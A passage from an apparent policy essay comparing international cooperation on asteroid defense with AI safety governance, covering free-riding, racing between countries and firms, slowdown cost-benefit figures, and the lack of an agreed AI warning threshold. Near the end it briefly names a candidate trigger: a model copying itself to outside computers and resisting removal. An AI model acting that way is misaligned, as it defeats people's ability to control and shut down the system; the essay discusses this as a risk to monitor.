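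Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group can still get such a benefit if one member gains enough to pay for it alone. In the Spaceguard search, that member was the United States. At about $12,000 per American life, the search was worth its cost to Americans hundreds of times over, and protecting people in other countries cost nothing extra. Free riding by those countries did no harm either, since NASA spent only a little money and gave no rival an advantage by paying alone.

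Research on AI safety works in much the same way. If American scientists find a method of making AI systems honest and publish it, other countries can use it for free, and that makes Americans safer too. Free-riding here leads to too little research. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious numbers, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the bill.

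Restraint is different, because a country that slows its own AI industry may fall behind one that does not. Chevalier fears that other countries, especially poorer ones that would gain more from quick growth, might speed up in response and add to the risk. Jones calls the same problem among companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had held back. Each company reasons that the dangerous system will be built anyway and that it would be more careful than its rivals.

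Whether that reasoning holds depends on how much of the risk would move elsewhere. Suppose a slowdown costs the United States $1 trillion and lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million a life, the benefit to Americans is $3.4 trillion, so slowing down is worthwhile even if no other country joins. Now suppose rivals take over most of the abandoned work and the chance falls by only 0.01 points. The benefit is then $340 billion, and slowing down alone is no longer worthwhile, though an agreement with the rivals still might be. The first case is more plausible if the United States has a long lead, because rivals could not quickly replace what it stopped building, and the second is more plausible if the race is close. This problem did not arise with asteroid defense, because no country could make an impact more likely by declining to search.

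### Who gets the warning

Two international bodies deal with asteroid threats, both set up after recommendations to the United Nations in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network brings together observatories and space agencies that track asteroids and calculate their orbits. It issues a warning when an object more than about 10 meters wide has a greater than 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. In the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, national space agencies discuss how to respond. The group starts to consider missions when an object larger than about 50 meters has a greater than 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. Neither body has spacecraft or a budget for deflecting asteroids, and governments make the decisions.

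The asteroid 2024 YR4 prompted the first formal notification to both groups in January 2025, The Space Review reports. In the United States, it also led to a meeting of several agencies, chaired by NASA's acting head. The new administration had taken office days earlier, and some officials were new to their jobs and needed the procedure explained. NASA's science chief, Nicky Fox, said the episode had "wrung out some of the kinks".

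Countries also cooperate without these bodies. Europe built Hera to examine the results of an American test, and NASA appointed 12 scientists to work on the mission.

| Job | Asteroids | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the facts | Minor Planet Center and the warning network | International AI Safety Report, and a United Nations scientific panel created in 2025 |
| Compare measurements | Observatories share every observation | A network of government testing institutes, without China |
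| Raise the alarm | The network, at a 1% chance of impact | No agreed threshold. A US–China channel for reporting incidents, announced in September 2026 |
| Plan a joint response | The mission planning group | None |

Governments cooperate most on AI where cooperation requires the least of them. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the support of about 30 countries and summarizes research without recommending policies. The testing institutes run joint exercises on the same models to see whether their results agree. But nobody has settled on an equivalent of the 1 percent impact probability that triggers asteroid warnings, or on which office in Beijing or Brussels should be notified first. The threshold would have to be an event or a test result, because governments would not all accept the same probability estimate. One candidate is a finding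 that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal.

Cooperation on asteroid defense has an untested weakness. A push too weak to make an asteroid miss the Earth would move the point of impact along a line across the globe, perhaps from one country to another. The space agencies have discussed the legal side of this, but they can only advise, and a government whose country was now in the asteroid's path might see the mission as an attack. In an AI emergency, governments would face a similar conflict from the start, because the country asked to switch off a system would probably be the one profiting from it.
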